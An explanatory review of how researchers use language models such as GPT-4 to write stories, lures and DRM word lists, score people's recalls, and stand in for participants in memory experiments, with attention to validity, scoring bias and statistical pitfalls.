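# Language models as stimulus writers and simulated participants in memory and psychology experiments

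## What memory experiments need and what a language model can supply

Psychologists who study memory give people something to learn and later test what they remember. This material, or stimulus, may be a story, a list of words or a set of sentences. For most of the field's history, researchers wrote or chose it by hand, but in recent years some have used large language models instead. A large language model (from here on, a model) is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Other researchers have had models take the test in place of people.

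In *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024) studied how memory for a story changes with its length, which requires many stories and many readers. They started from spoken accounts of real events that the linguist William Labov had collected and divided into clauses, the smallest units that still tell part of the story. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote stories on other subjects with the same number of clauses and a similar course of events. The final set had eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses, six of them written by GPT-4. Roughly 200 people read each story online. Half wrote down what they remembered, and half judged whether particular clauses had been in the story. GPT-4 also wrote the false clauses for the second task and scored the written recalls clause by clause.

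A language model can do three jobs in a memory experiment. As a writer, it produces the materials. As a rater, it scores or classifies a text, which may be a material (how coherent is this story?) or a person's answer (does this recall contain clause 7?). As a simulated participant, it takes the test itself, under a prompt to respond as a person would. Georgiou and colleagues used GPT-4 as a writer and as a rater of recalls. They judged the stories' coherence themselves, and all the recalls came from people, though they technically could have asked GPT-4 to recall the stories too. Success in one job is weak evidence of success in the others. When a model writes a story, the answers of the people who read it show whether it works, but a simulated participant's answers go unchecked unless somebody also tests people.

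### Free recall, recognition and false memory

In free recall, people report everything they remember, in any order and without cues. The score for a word list is the number of words recalled. People retell stories in their own words, so Georgiou and colleagues counted clauses instead. People recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle (primacy and recency), so a plot of recall against position is U-shaped. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, a Stanford University report, participants practiced the words aloud during study. They practiced early words more than the rest and were very likely to recall the words they had repeated just before the test, which would explain both ends of the U.

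In a recognition test, people see items one at a time and say whether each was in the studied material. Some of the items are lures, which were not in it but could have been. Lures are there to measure guessing. Georgiou and colleagues assume that a reader who has retained a clause always accepts it, and that a reader who has not retained it accepts it as often as a lure. Let $P_h$ be the share of true clauses that readers accept, $P_f$ the share of lures they accept, and $M$ the number of clauses retained out of $L$. Then

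$$P_h = \frac{M}{L} + \left(1 - \frac{M}{L}\right)P_f, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \frac{M}{L} = \frac{P_h - P_f}{1 - P_f}.$$

If readers accept 80% of the true clauses and 20% of the lures, they retained an estimated 75% of the story. The same change to a story can affect recall and recognition differently. When Georgiou and colleagues shuffled a story's clauses, recall fell sharply but recognition hardly changed.

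Readers forget the exact wording of a text much faster than its content, as shown in experiments going back to Sachs (1967), *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*. Zimny and co-authors tested readers after delays of up to four days with original sentences, paraphrases and inferences from the text, and found that memory for the wording, the meaning and the situation described decayed at different rates. This matters when writing lures, because a lure that rewords a true clause tests memory for wording, while one that adds a new event tests memory for what happened.

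Gist can also produce false memories. A DRM list, named after Deese, Roediger and McDermott, consists of words related to one absent word, the critical word. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) read six such lists to 36 students; one included *bed*, *rest* and *awake* but not *sleep*. Although told not to guess, the students recalled the critical word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. They recalled other words that weren't on the list for only 14% of the lists. In a later recognition test, they said they had heard 84% of the critical words, 86% of the studied words and 2% of unrelated new words. They were sure they had heard 58% of the critical words.

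### How a model produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a researcher gives a model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "picture", which is one token, and "picnic", which is two. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) explains that after "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, and that changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. A persona prompt tells the model what kind of person to answer as, and this description shifts the probabilities of the words that follow in the same way.

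Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses between possible continuations. Suppose two continuations have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares both numbers and rescales them to about 0.94 and 0.06. Close to 0, the model picks the likelier one almost every time. Georgiou and colleagues report a temperature of 0.6 for a sample story and 0.3 for the lures. Even at 0, the output of many commercial models can vary slightly, because the hardware rounds its arithmetic and does not always perform the operations in the same order.

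Training a model to follow instructions and give useful, truthful answers makes it more useful as a writer or rater, but may make it a worse simulated participant, because researchers want participants to make human errors. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022), GPT models simulated people estimating obscure quantities. With the later models, most simulated participants gave exactly correct answers, even for the melting point of aluminum (660 °C). Earlier models did not do this, and the researchers suspected that the extra training caused the difference.

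Those models are long out of date, but current ones have, if anything, a bigger problem with memory tests. People have to answer from memory once they finish reading, whereas the studied material normally stays in a model's input, and the model can draw on any earlier token while it answers. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, and every model repeated 20. Prompting the models to answer like human participants did not change the digit result for any of them. Models can get worse at using their input when it is very long, but the stories and lists in memory experiments are short by comparison.

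### From hand-picked stories to simulated participants

Psychologists usually credit Frederic Bartlett with the first experiments on false memory. In work published in 1932, he had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale, and recall it several times. He printed sample retellings but no totals, and drew from them a lasting distinction between reproducing material and reconstructing it, or filling in what is missing. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), Bergman and Roediger gave the same tale to new readers and tested them after 15 minutes, a week and six months. However often researchers reuse a single story, they can't tell from it which results hold for stories in general.

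Researchers solved this problem earlier for word lists by publishing norms, which are averages of how people rate words or respond to them. Deese built his lists from 1954 norms that recorded which words people think of when they hear another. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, later measured 36 DRM lists directly. At least 60% of people falsely recalled each of the words *window* and *sleep* after the matching list, but only 10% falsely recalled *king*. Although all the lists had the same purpose, a researcher who picked a few without checking the norms could get a large effect or almost none.

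The idea of replacing human participants with language models came from three papers published in 2023, two of which had circulated as drafts the year before. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of real respondents to US surveys and compared the answers of this "silicon sample" with those of the respondents. In one test, human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human-written word lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Aher and colleagues simulated samples of participants in classic experiments. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the last electric shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's judgments of 464 moral scenarios and the average human judgment.

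Dillion and colleagues expected models to supplement people, for example in trying out questions, and warned that any one model can act as only a single participant. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable. None of the three proposals tested memory for studied material. Results on surveys and similar tasks have stayed mixed since. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which simulated answers matched people on some outcomes and misrepresented groups on others.

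### Reliability and validity

A procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A result is valid if it supports the conclusion drawn from it, which here is usually about people. Psychologists commonly split validity into four questions, and using a language model can weaken validity on each of them, whatever the model is used for.

Reliability is the easiest to lose. For each template, Georgiou and colleagues generated about ten stories, which varied in coherence, and kept the two they judged most coherent. Another laboratory using the same prompt would get different stories and might well choose differently. GPT-4's ratings also drifted when OpenAI updated the model, so the researchers switched to a frozen version for their analysis. Simulated participants drift as well. Xie and Qiu's 2026 review, *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models*, lists a 2024 study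 by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same ChatGPT prompt gave significantly different results over three months. The models have changed since then, but Conde and colleagues still warn that commercial models may behave differently from one run of an experiment to the next.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. If the writer produces lures that don't fit the story, such as dolphins in a tale about boy scouts, readers reject them all and $P_f$ drops to zero. In the example above, the estimate of what people retained then rises from 75% to 80%, although nobody remembers more. As a rater, GPT-4 often counted one summarizing sentence as recall of every clause it covered, so the recall score for the 130-clause story was well above the number of clauses people had written. That is a fault if the study is about detail, but perhaps not if it is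 about gist. For a simulated participant, a span of 20 digits measures access to the input. Even a humanlike error is not enough to establish construct validity. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports that models falsely accept critical words, as people do, but show no U-shaped curve at the list lengths tested.

A study has internal validity if the difference between its conditions comes from what the researcher varied. Two of the GPT-4 stories used by Georgiou and colleagues have 54 clauses each and describe a prayer for a sick relative, one in a park and the other in a church. They have 478 and 617 words, with reading times of 201 and 269 seconds. Georgiou and colleagues did not compare the two settings, but a study that did so with these texts could not separate the effect of setting from that of length. Order can distort a model's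 ratings in a similar way, because earlier ratings in a conversation influence later ones. If all the words for one condition come first, this alone can create a difference between conditions. Conde and colleagues advise a fresh query for every word and suggest rating the list in two different orders as a check. In their experience, a correlation below about 0.96 suggests that the ratings depend on order. Simulated participants can be affected by contamination, which means that the model's training text includes the study. The model may then repeat the known outcome for each condition, whatever the effect of the manipulation. Aher and colleagues thought it almost certain that their models' training data described the classic experiments, so they wrote new variants of three of them.

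A result has external validity if it extends to other people and other materials. One of Labov's speakers told how his brother put a knife in his head, and two of the experiment's stories came from this template. A best friend pushes the narrator into a pool in one and into a lake in the other, so the second story adds very little variety. Model ratings may also fail to extend to other languages, since models tend to work best in English, and good agreement with English norms does not guarantee good agreement in a language with less training text. As for simulated participants, Dillion and colleagues noted that the training data do not represent the cultures of peoples such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Naming the population in the prompt helps up to a point. In a 2026 test on European survey data, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person*, adding a country label raised the median correlation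 between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

The last question is whether the statistical inference is sound. Georgiou and colleagues had a hundred readers per task but at most two stories of any length, which is a small sample for a claim about stories. A hundred ratings from one model can estimate that model's answer precisely, but if the model misjudges a particular clause, it may do so in every recall, and more data will not average out the mistake. Simulated participants also tend to vary too little. Bisbee and colleagues found less variation in ChatGPT's answers than in real surveys, and every model reached the same ceiling in Wang and colleagues' digit task. A significance test that treats simulated participants as independent people can make a result look far more certain than it is.

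A researcher can also keep changing the prompt, the temperature or the model until the simulated data agree with the human data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeats Argyle and colleagues' procedure with different settings to see whether the estimated agreement changes. To guard against such tuning, Aher and colleagues revised a prompt only until the model reliably gave answers in the required form, and looked at the outcomes afterwards.

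## Writing stories for recall and recognition tests

A person who retains $M$ words from a random list recalls on average $R=\sqrt{3\pi M/2}$ of them, or about 11 words out of 25 and 22 out of 100. Georgiou and colleagues (*Learning & Memory*, 2025) wanted to find the corresponding rule for stories. They used GPT-4 because it takes a long time to write suitable stories and score hundreds of retellings by hand.

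### From a spoken story to a scored recall

GPT-4 based each of its stories on one of Labov's spoken accounts. Labov's speakers pause, repeat themselves and use dialect, which makes the transcripts awkward to read on a screen. The researchers gave GPT-4 each account's numbered clauses and asked for a personal story of the same length and structure about something completely different. They told it to do more than replace the people, places and things.

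In the 18-clause template about the knife, the narrator tells his brother to stop talking about a rat, and the brother stabs him. In GPT-4's story about the pool, a friend sees a bee near the narrator's face at a wedding reception and pushes her into the water. In clause 10, the template's remark that kids don't have to listen becomes a remark that friends don't always think. At the end, the doctor's comment that a little more would have killed the boy becomes a cousin's comment that a few more inches would have landed the narrator on the cake. Each clause has the same function as its counterpart in the template, and nobody has to divide the new story by hand. But replacing a stabbing with a party mishap shows that stories with the same number and function of clauses can still differ in emotional force, which may affect how well people remember them.

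GPT-4 wrote two stories from each of three templates, with 18, 32 and 54 clauses. The other two stories, with 19 and 130 clauses, came from human speakers. The study's findings about stories longer than 54 clauses therefore come only from the 130-clause human story.

The text scrolled across the screen at about 12 characters per second, so every reader had the same amount of time and could not go back. The shortest story took about a minute and the longest ten. The recall group then typed what they remembered, in as much detail as they could. For one story this group had only 56 people. In the recognition group, each reader answered yes or no to ten clauses drawn at random from a pool of true clauses and an equal number of lures. For the 130-clause story the pool held 260 items, and 99 readers gave 990 answers. That is fewer than four answers per item, which is enough to estimate retention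 for the whole story but far too few for any single clause.

The researchers made the lures by asking GPT-4 to insert new items between the existing clauses. The items had to be about as long as the clauses and add new plot elements that made sense. In a sample based on the knife story, the family is sitting shiva, and GPT-4 added that relatives and friends filled the house. That detail fits the scene, so a reader can't easily reject it on content. Other lures differ from the true clauses in style. "The sun was setting, casting an eerie glow on the scene" comes right after a fragment of Coney Island speech, so a reader might reject it on style alone, without remembering anything.

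For scoring, GPT-4 received the story, its numbered clauses and one person's recall. For each clause, it had to quote the part of the recall that contained the information or state that there was none. In the 19-clause story, a boy scout gets cramps while swimming and the scoutmaster watches without helping. One reader wrote that "even the scoutmaster looked on", and GPT-4 counted two clauses as recalled, one about watching and one about paying no attention. It credited this reader with 8 of the 19 clauses in total. The quotes let a person check each decision without rescoring the whole recall.

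### How lures affect the estimate of retention

The formula given earlier for the retained share, $(P_h-P_f)/(1-P_f)$, is only as good as the lures. A reader rejects a true clause only if she has not retained it and does not guess "yes". If $g$ is the probability of guessing "yes" to a clause that she has not retained, then

$$1-P_h=\left(1-\frac{M}{L}\right)(1-g).$$

Nobody can observe $g$ directly, because nobody knows which of the accepted clauses were guesses, so the formula has $P_f$ in its place.

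Suppose that readers retain 16 clauses of a 32-clause story and guess "yes" to 30% of the rest. Their hit rate is then $P_h=0.5+0.5\times0.30=0.65$. If the lures are as plausible as the forgotten clauses, readers accept 30% of them too, so $P_f$ is 0.30 and the formula correctly gives 16 clauses. If the lures are so easy to reject that readers accept only 5%, the formula overestimates retention at $0.60/0.95$ of 32, or about 20 clauses.

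The formula multiplies the forgotten share by $(1-g)/(1-P_f)$. With the easy lures this factor is $0.70/0.95$, or about 0.74, so the estimate misses roughly a quarter of the forgetting. The error grows with the amount forgotten. If people had retained 90% of the same story, easy lures would add less than one clause to the estimate of what they remembered. Bad lures therefore make poorly remembered stories look better remembered than they are, and shrink the measured difference between an easy condition and a hard one.

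Lures can also be too plausible. In the knife story the narrator bleeds like a pig, and one of GPT-4's lures has him feel the blood soak through his clothes. Many readers will have imagined that, and some may falsely remember reading it, as people do with the critical word of a DRM list. If such lures raised $P_f$ to 0.45 while the guessing rate for forgotten clauses stayed at 0.30, the formula would give fewer than 12 clauses instead of 16.

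Researchers can easily check the lures by showing them, along with the true clauses, to people who have not read the story. If these people can tell which are which, the style or content of the lures reveals that they are false. Researchers can also read the lures to find any that the story implies, since participants may accept these even if they remember the story well.

### Length, order and meaning

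Both the number of clauses retained and the number recalled grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. Readers retained about 70% of the clauses. Retaining four times as many clauses from a story roughly quadruples recall, while retaining four times as many words from a list only doubles it. Georgiou and colleagues connect this difference with the order of recall, since people retell a story from beginning to end but jump back and forth in a list. In the theory behind the square-root rule, each recalled word leads to a similar one until the search keeps returning to the same words and reaches no new ones.

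For four of the stories, other participants read the clauses in random order. Their recall fell sharply, while recognition hardly changed. They recalled the clauses in an order closer to the original story than to the one they had read. They also recalled even less than the word-list rule predicts for the same number of retained items. The researchers suggest that people held back clauses they couldn't fit into a coherent story, since the instructions asked them to recall "the story". The size of the shuffled pieces also seems to matter. In a 1977 experiment by Kintsch, Mandel and Kozminsky, people who read a story with its paragraphs shuffled wrote summaries as good as those of people who read it in order.

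Recognition was also nearly independent of recall within the stories. When Georgiou and colleagues sorted all clauses into 15 groups by how often people recalled them, the acceptance rate differed by less than 0.15 between the top and bottom groups. Their explanation is that a clause can feel familiar even if a reader could never have produced it unaided. This fits the data, but it means that a clause counted as "retained" may only feel familiar. Recall is therefore a better test of whether people understood a story, because a recognition test of single clauses may not show whether they did.

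Some clauses are much easier to recall than others. In the story about the pool, 86% of readers recalled the push and 89% the bee, and the five clauses that people recalled most often make a passable summary. GPT-4's story about a prayer in a church ends with reflections on faith and miracles, and none of its last eight clauses is among the nine best recalled. To predict such differences from the text alone, the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(c_i)$ is the embedding of clause $i$ and $E(C)$ that of the whole story, the similarity score is

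$$S_i=\frac{E(c_i)\cdot E(C)}{\lVert E(c_i)\rVert\,\lVert E(C)\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The score correlated with recall at 0.80 in the 19-clause story and at 0.58 in one of the 32-clause stories. The correlation was significant in most of the stories but tended to weaken as they got longer. Lee and Chen (2022), in *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, had found something similar with films: people remembered an event better if it had stronger links in meaning or cause to the other events.

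Part of the correlation may come from clause length. One clause of the boy scout story is the single word "racing", which offers little to recall and has little in common with the story as a whole. The analysis does not separate the two explanations. Before using the score to choose or match clauses, a researcher should check that it still predicts recall among clauses of equal length.

### How well GPT-4 scored the recalls

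All the recall results depend on GPT-4's scoring. To check it, three of the researchers and GPT-4 scored the same 30 recalls of a separate story, about a panic attack at work. For each piece of the story, they computed the share of readers who had recalled it. GPT-4's shares correlated at 0.94 with the average of the three human scorers. The supplement, *Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, also reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 between GPT-4 and the individual scorers. Correlations between pairs of human scorers ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, so by this measure GPT-4 agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed among themselves.

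However, a correlation ignores the overall level of recall. If a scorer credited every clause to an extra 10% of readers, the correlation would not change, but readers would seem to remember more. GPT-3.5 did roughly this in the same test, scoring nearly every clause too high. GPT-4 came close to the human level on this story, but the next example shows that this doesn't always happen.

Martinez, in *Scoring Story Recall for Individual Differences Research*, had 235 people recall nine short stories, then had five trained raters and GPT-4 score the recalls. With the stories combined, the two methods ranked people almost identically. But on one set of three stories, GPT-4's scores averaged 83.7%, compared with 65.9% from the raters. The gap was 22 points for one story in that set, while for a story in another set GPT-4's average was 5 points lower than the raters'. Some of GPT-4's scores exceeded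 the possible maximum, reaching 118%. Martinez had asked it for a single total per recall, which is harder to check than a list of clauses with quotations. GPT-4's scoring took about an hour and cost $14, while the human scoring took about 105 hours. Either method would have worked for comparing how much different people remember, but GPT-4's scores could have given the wrong answer about which story people remember better.

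The check by Georgiou and colleagues also concerned groups, where a mistake about one reader matters less because scores are averaged over 30 people. Scores for individuals are harder to get right. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score a clinical memory test taken by 28 older people, half of them with mild cognitive impairment. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.65. The human raters did not agree very well with each other either, which may account for some of the difference. But the model's scores also varied from run to run, and the researchers considered it too early to use the model clinically.

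All these scorers date from 2024 or earlier, and scores can change from one model version to the next. A current model probably makes fewer mistakes, but researchers won't know the size and direction of its bias on a new story until they score a sample by hand, which Martinez recommends in any case. The sample should include recalls from every condition, and the researcher should compare the average hand and model scores as well as check the correlation between them.

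### Summaries and the linear rule

Summaries are hard to score for recall, even for careful human scorers. Suppose a story spends 20 clauses on a mother screaming, hitting her head against a wall and fighting off nurses, and a reader writes that she was hysterical. A scorer could count that as recalling 20 clauses, one or none. The reader's sentence conveys the gist of all 20 but doesn't show that the reader remembers details such as the wall. A strict scorer could therefore give a good one-sentence summary of a whole story a score of zero.

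GPT-4 scored such cases leniently. Zhong, Can and colleagues (2025), in *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, print a 21-clause recall of a 194-clause story like the one just described, together with GPT-4's list of the story clauses that each recall clause covers. The list matches a single recall clause about the hysterical mother to 21 story clauses. Altogether it contains 85 different story clauses, which would mean the reader recalled 44% of the story, or about 11% if each recall clause may count only once. The list also wrongly matches the recall's clause 20, "The news was devastating", to the story's clause 20, in which nurses put the daughter back in bed, apparently because GPT-4 mixed up the two numberings. Such mix-ups affected about 1% of clauses for this story and less for shorter ones.

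The linear rule for recall depends on GPT-4's generous scoring. Readers of the shorter stories wrote more clauses than GPT-4 credited them with, but readers of the 130-clause story wrote only about 75% as many as it credited. If recall is measured by the clauses people wrote, it no longer grows in proportion to story length once the longest story is included. Georgiou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the linear rule to fail for longer stories anyway. They found that the amount of the story covered by people's recalls grew in proportion to its length, while the recalls themselves grew more slowly. The check with 30 recalls can't show whether GPT-4 was too generous with the 130-clause story, because that story has 1,469 words and the panic story used in the check has only 374.

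One way around the problem is to score recall in larger units. In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* (2025), Panela, Barnett and colleagues had 20 people read and retell three excerpts of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir. GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 3.0 divided the texts into events, and the human readers' divisions agreed better with the models' than with one another. The researchers then used embeddings to measure how similar each event was to a person's retelling, and found that this similarity can be used to estimate recall. This method rightly gives people credit for summarizing an event, but researchers can't tell from a similarity score which details a person remembered.

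### The random tree model

Zhong and colleagues treated summarizing as the thing to explain. In their model, a reader stores $N$ clauses of a story as a tree. The top of the tree stands for the whole story. Three dividers placed at random among the clauses split it into up to four parts, and the same happens to each part in turn, until a part is a single clause or fails to split. To recall the story, the reader works down from the top, goes no further than the fourth level, and expresses each part reached there, or any smaller branch that ended earlier, in one clause. Three rounds of splitting into four give at most $4^3=64$ parts, so no recall can have more than 64 clauses. Averaged over all random trees, its length is

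$$C=64\sum_{m=1}^{N}\binom{N}{m}\frac{(-1)^{m+1}}{\binom{m+3}{3}^{3}}.$$

This works out to about 13 clauses for $N=20$, 22 for $N=50$ and 30 for $N=100$. When the amount stored doubles from 50 to 100 clauses, the recall gets only 8 clauses longer, so each recalled clause has to cover more of the story. The researchers took both fours from the common estimate that people can hold about four things in working memory, rather than fitting them to their data.

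The model was compared with recalls of 11 stories. Eight came from the earlier study, and the three new ones, with 81, 122 and 194 clauses, came from human speakers. Without any tuning, the model closely predicted the lengths of the recalls and how much of the story each recall clause covered.

However, the model explains only part of the results. It can't predict $N$, so the researchers estimated it by counting the story clauses that GPT-4 had matched to at least one clause of the recall. This count is nearly the same quantity as the recall score of the earlier study, and it came to about half the length of the story. The model takes that half as given, and it doesn't explain why recognition tests put retention at about 70%. Zhong and colleagues suppose that some retained clauses never become part of the tree, but they have no theory of which ones or why.

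They also repeated the matching with another model, DeepSeek-V3. The two models agreed perfectly on most recall clauses but hardly at all on those that summarized a lot, yet the overall statistics were similar. This supports using such matchings for averages, but not relying on either model's matching of a particular summary.

The tree model may also help compare stories by different authors. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used newer models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1, to split texts into smaller and smaller parts, and looked for the number of parts per split that fitted best. The best fit was four parts for fiction from Reddit, three for children's stories by people and two for children's stories by AI. If a reader has to keep the parts in mind, the AI stories might be easier to follow. The evidence for this is thin,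 because with Llama, two parts per split fitted the AI stories only slightly better than three or four, and the two sets of children's stories may differ in much more than who wrote them. Only tests on readers can show whether people remember model-written stories differently.

### One model in several roles

GPT-4 wrote most of the stories and the lures, divided the recalls into clauses and scored them. Another OpenAI model produced the embeddings. When models with similar training do several of these steps, an error in one step can be mistaken for a finding in another.

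If GPT-4 tends to credit a clause whenever a reader's recall conveys the gist of the story, clauses close to the gist would get high recall scores. Their embeddings would also be close to that of the whole story, so similarity and recall scores would correlate even if readers recalled all clauses equally often.

Two findings make this less worrying. The correlation of 0.80 came from the boy scout story, which a human told, so GPT-4's writing can't explain it. An embedding model from a different company, Mixedbread, also predicted recall, though less well. But GPT-4 scored the recalls in both cases. Correlating the similarity scores with human scores for a few dozen recalls would resolve most of the remaining doubt. The scoring is less of a concern for the recognition results, since people gave the yes-or-no answers themselves.

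GPT-4's lures probably match the style of its own stories better than that of a transcript of someone talking, and the longest story in the recognition test was such a transcript. If the lures for that story were easier to reject for that reason, the formula overstates how much people retained of it, at the length that matters most for the linear rule. Comparing $P_f$ across stories is a simple way to check for this problem.

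Using one model to write the stories and another to score the responses avoids the most obvious circularity. But models trained on much the same text may share a weakness, such as scoring summaries too generously, and agreement between them won't reveal it. A human scorer who doesn't know the hypothesis is the better safeguard.

### Stories from one template are not independent

Experiments with language have two samples, one of people and one of materials. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticized psychologists for treating only the people as a sample. If a hundred people recall story A better than story B, the difference will probably hold for other people who read A and B, but it may not hold for other stories of the kinds A and B were meant to represent. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found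 that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should (a tenfold increase would raise a 5% rate to 50%).

A language model can write 40 stories as easily as two, but this may not solve the problem, because stories from the same template resemble each other. In one of GPT-4's two 32-clause stories, a police chief's daughter threatens to run away because her father keeps scolding her about the narrator. In the other, a cat lady's grandson makes the same threat because of his grandmother. Both stories end with a police officer advising the narrator to leave or lie low, because the angry relative never forgets anything. If people find one of these stories easy to remember, they'll probably find the other easy too.

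The loss is easy to calculate. Let $n$ be the number of stories, $m$ the number per template and $\rho$ the correlation between stories from the same template in whatever the study measures, such as average recall. The stories then carry as much information about the overall average as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 40 stories from 4 templates and a correlation of 0.3, this is $40/3.7$, or about 11. Generating more stories hardly helps, because with 4 templates the number can never exceed $4/0.3$, or about 13. If the same 40 stories came from 20 templates, they would be worth about 31. The value of 0.3 is only an example, and a researcher needs results from several templates, with more than one story each, to estimate the real one.

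The problem is worse for the effect of length in the study by Georgiou and colleagues. Each new story has the same number of clauses as its template, and the eight stories come from only five originals, with 18, 19, 32, 54 and 130 clauses. However many people took part, the line relating recall to length is fitted to at most five independent points, and the last is far from the rest. If the speaker of the 130-clause story happened to be unusually good, this alone could bend the line. The three long stories that Zhong and colleagues added help, because they come from other speakers. The scrambling result is more reliable, because each scrambled story has the same clauses as its original and differences between stories largely cancel out, but it is based on only four stories.

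The usual remedy today is a mixed model, a statistical model that allows for random differences among both people and materials. It only accounts for the groupings the researcher includes, so for generated stories the template has to be one of them. Four or five templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. Researchers do better to collect more templates at the start and have the language model write one or two stories from each. A study of story length needs several templates of each length, or a prompt that produces short and long versions of the same story.

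## Writing and rating word lists and sentences

Word lists and sentences are short enough for a researcher to control almost word by word, which is hardly possible with a story. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people remember concrete words such as *apple* better than abstract ones such as *justice*. Apart from concreteness, her two sets of words should differ as little as possible. But people tend to learn concrete words at a younger age, so a difference in recall could come from that instead.

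The order of work stays the same when a language model proposes the words. The psychologist first writes down the property to vary, such as concreteness, and the properties to hold constant, such as length, frequency and emotional tone. She then has the model write more items than she needs, perhaps 200 words for a final 60, because many will drop out. She deletes duplicates and items from published materials, which some participants may know and which may appear with their ratings in the model's training text. From the rest she picks two sets that match on the properties to hold constant. A sample of people then rates the items to check that the sets differ in the property she chose to vary and in none of the others on her list. Finally, she tests whether the materials produce a well-replicated effect, preferably in an experiment that also includes hand-made materials.

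### False-memory lists from ChatGPT

A DRM list works if its words make people think of the critical word. The usual measure is backward associative strength, the share of people who answer with the critical word when they hear a word from the list. If 40 out of 100 people answer "sleep" to "bed", the strength is 0.40. Researchers normally look these numbers up in norms, which exist for only a few languages.

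In *DRM lists created with ChatGPT*, Şahin (2024) asked the chatbot for ten critical words with associated words for each, in descending order of backward associative strength. The final lists had eight Turkish words each. Forty-four people studied them online, with a list of unrelated words at the beginning and another at the end to absorb primacy and recency effects. They then saw pairs of words and had to pick the one they had studied. When a pair contained a critical word, they picked correctly 73% of the time and mistook the critical word for the studied one 27% of the time. They picked correctly in 85% of the pairs with other related words and 86% of those with unrelated words.

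So ChatGPT can write lists that produce false memories, but Şahin did not test any published lists, so we don't know how its lists compare. The 27% also can't be compared with the 84% false recognition that Roediger and McDermott found, because they showed one word at a time, while Şahin showed pairs, where guessing is right half the time. Şahin's test also had only five critical words, which is very few given how much the published lists differ in strength.

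The evidence on how these false memories feel is weaker than the article suggests. In the abstract, Şahin writes that people mostly claimed to "remember" the critical words they had wrongly picked, as they do in the classic experiments. But in the article's table, people wrongly picked the critical word and said they "remembered" it in 9% of cases, and wrongly picked it and said they just "knew" they had seen it in 17%.

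The lists also look different from the classic ones. All ten critical words are abstract, such as the Turkish words for freedom, love and peace, and many of the list words are near-synonyms. The list for *özgürlük* (freedom) starts with *hürriyet*, which also means freedom, and includes *özerklik* and *otonomi*, which both mean autonomy. In the classic list for *sleep*, words like *bed* and *awake* bring sleep to mind without meaning the same thing. ChatGPT was supposed to order the words by associative strength, but Şahin does not report checking the order against people's associations.

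In a second experiment, 40 people studied ChatGPT lists about climate change. Şahin expected people who accept climate change to form more false memories from these lists than people who deny it, but found no difference. However, the sample included hardly any strong deniers, and the average score on a six-point denial scale was 1.98. Word type also had no significant effect on the wrong answers, so it isn't clear that the themed lists produced the DRM effect. One possible reason is that the lists overlap. ChatGPT's list for *doğa* (nature) included *taşkın* and *tufan*, which both mean flood, while *sel*, another word for flood, was the critical word of a different list. Researchers who ask for many lists on one theme should check for such overlaps before testing participants.

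### Lists from word vectors

The False Memory Generator, a free program, avoids most of this overlap by design. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program builds lists from word vectors, which are embeddings of single words.

The program first sorts the vocabulary into clusters of similar words and builds each list from a different cluster. Within a cluster it marks off a neighborhood, for example the 50 words closest to a central word, and draws the words to be studied from it at random. It then averages their vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ to find the center of the list,

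$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i,$$

and looks for the word whose vector is most similar to $c$, using the same cosine measure as in the analysis of story clauses. If this word is not one of the studied words, it becomes the critical word. Otherwise the program draws again, and after 500 failed attempts it starts from a different central word. Unrelated lures come from outside all the neighborhoods, and no word appears in more than one list.

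To test the program, Petilli and colleagues had 57 Italian students study 12 lists of 15 words. The students later accepted as studied 60% of the studied words, 41% of the critical words and 8% of the unrelated lures. In a second experiment with 58 students, the program chose six new words per list at varying distances from the center. The students accepted 25% of the three closer words and 11% of the three more distant ones, and the exact distance predicted their errors better than whether a word was classed as close or distant.

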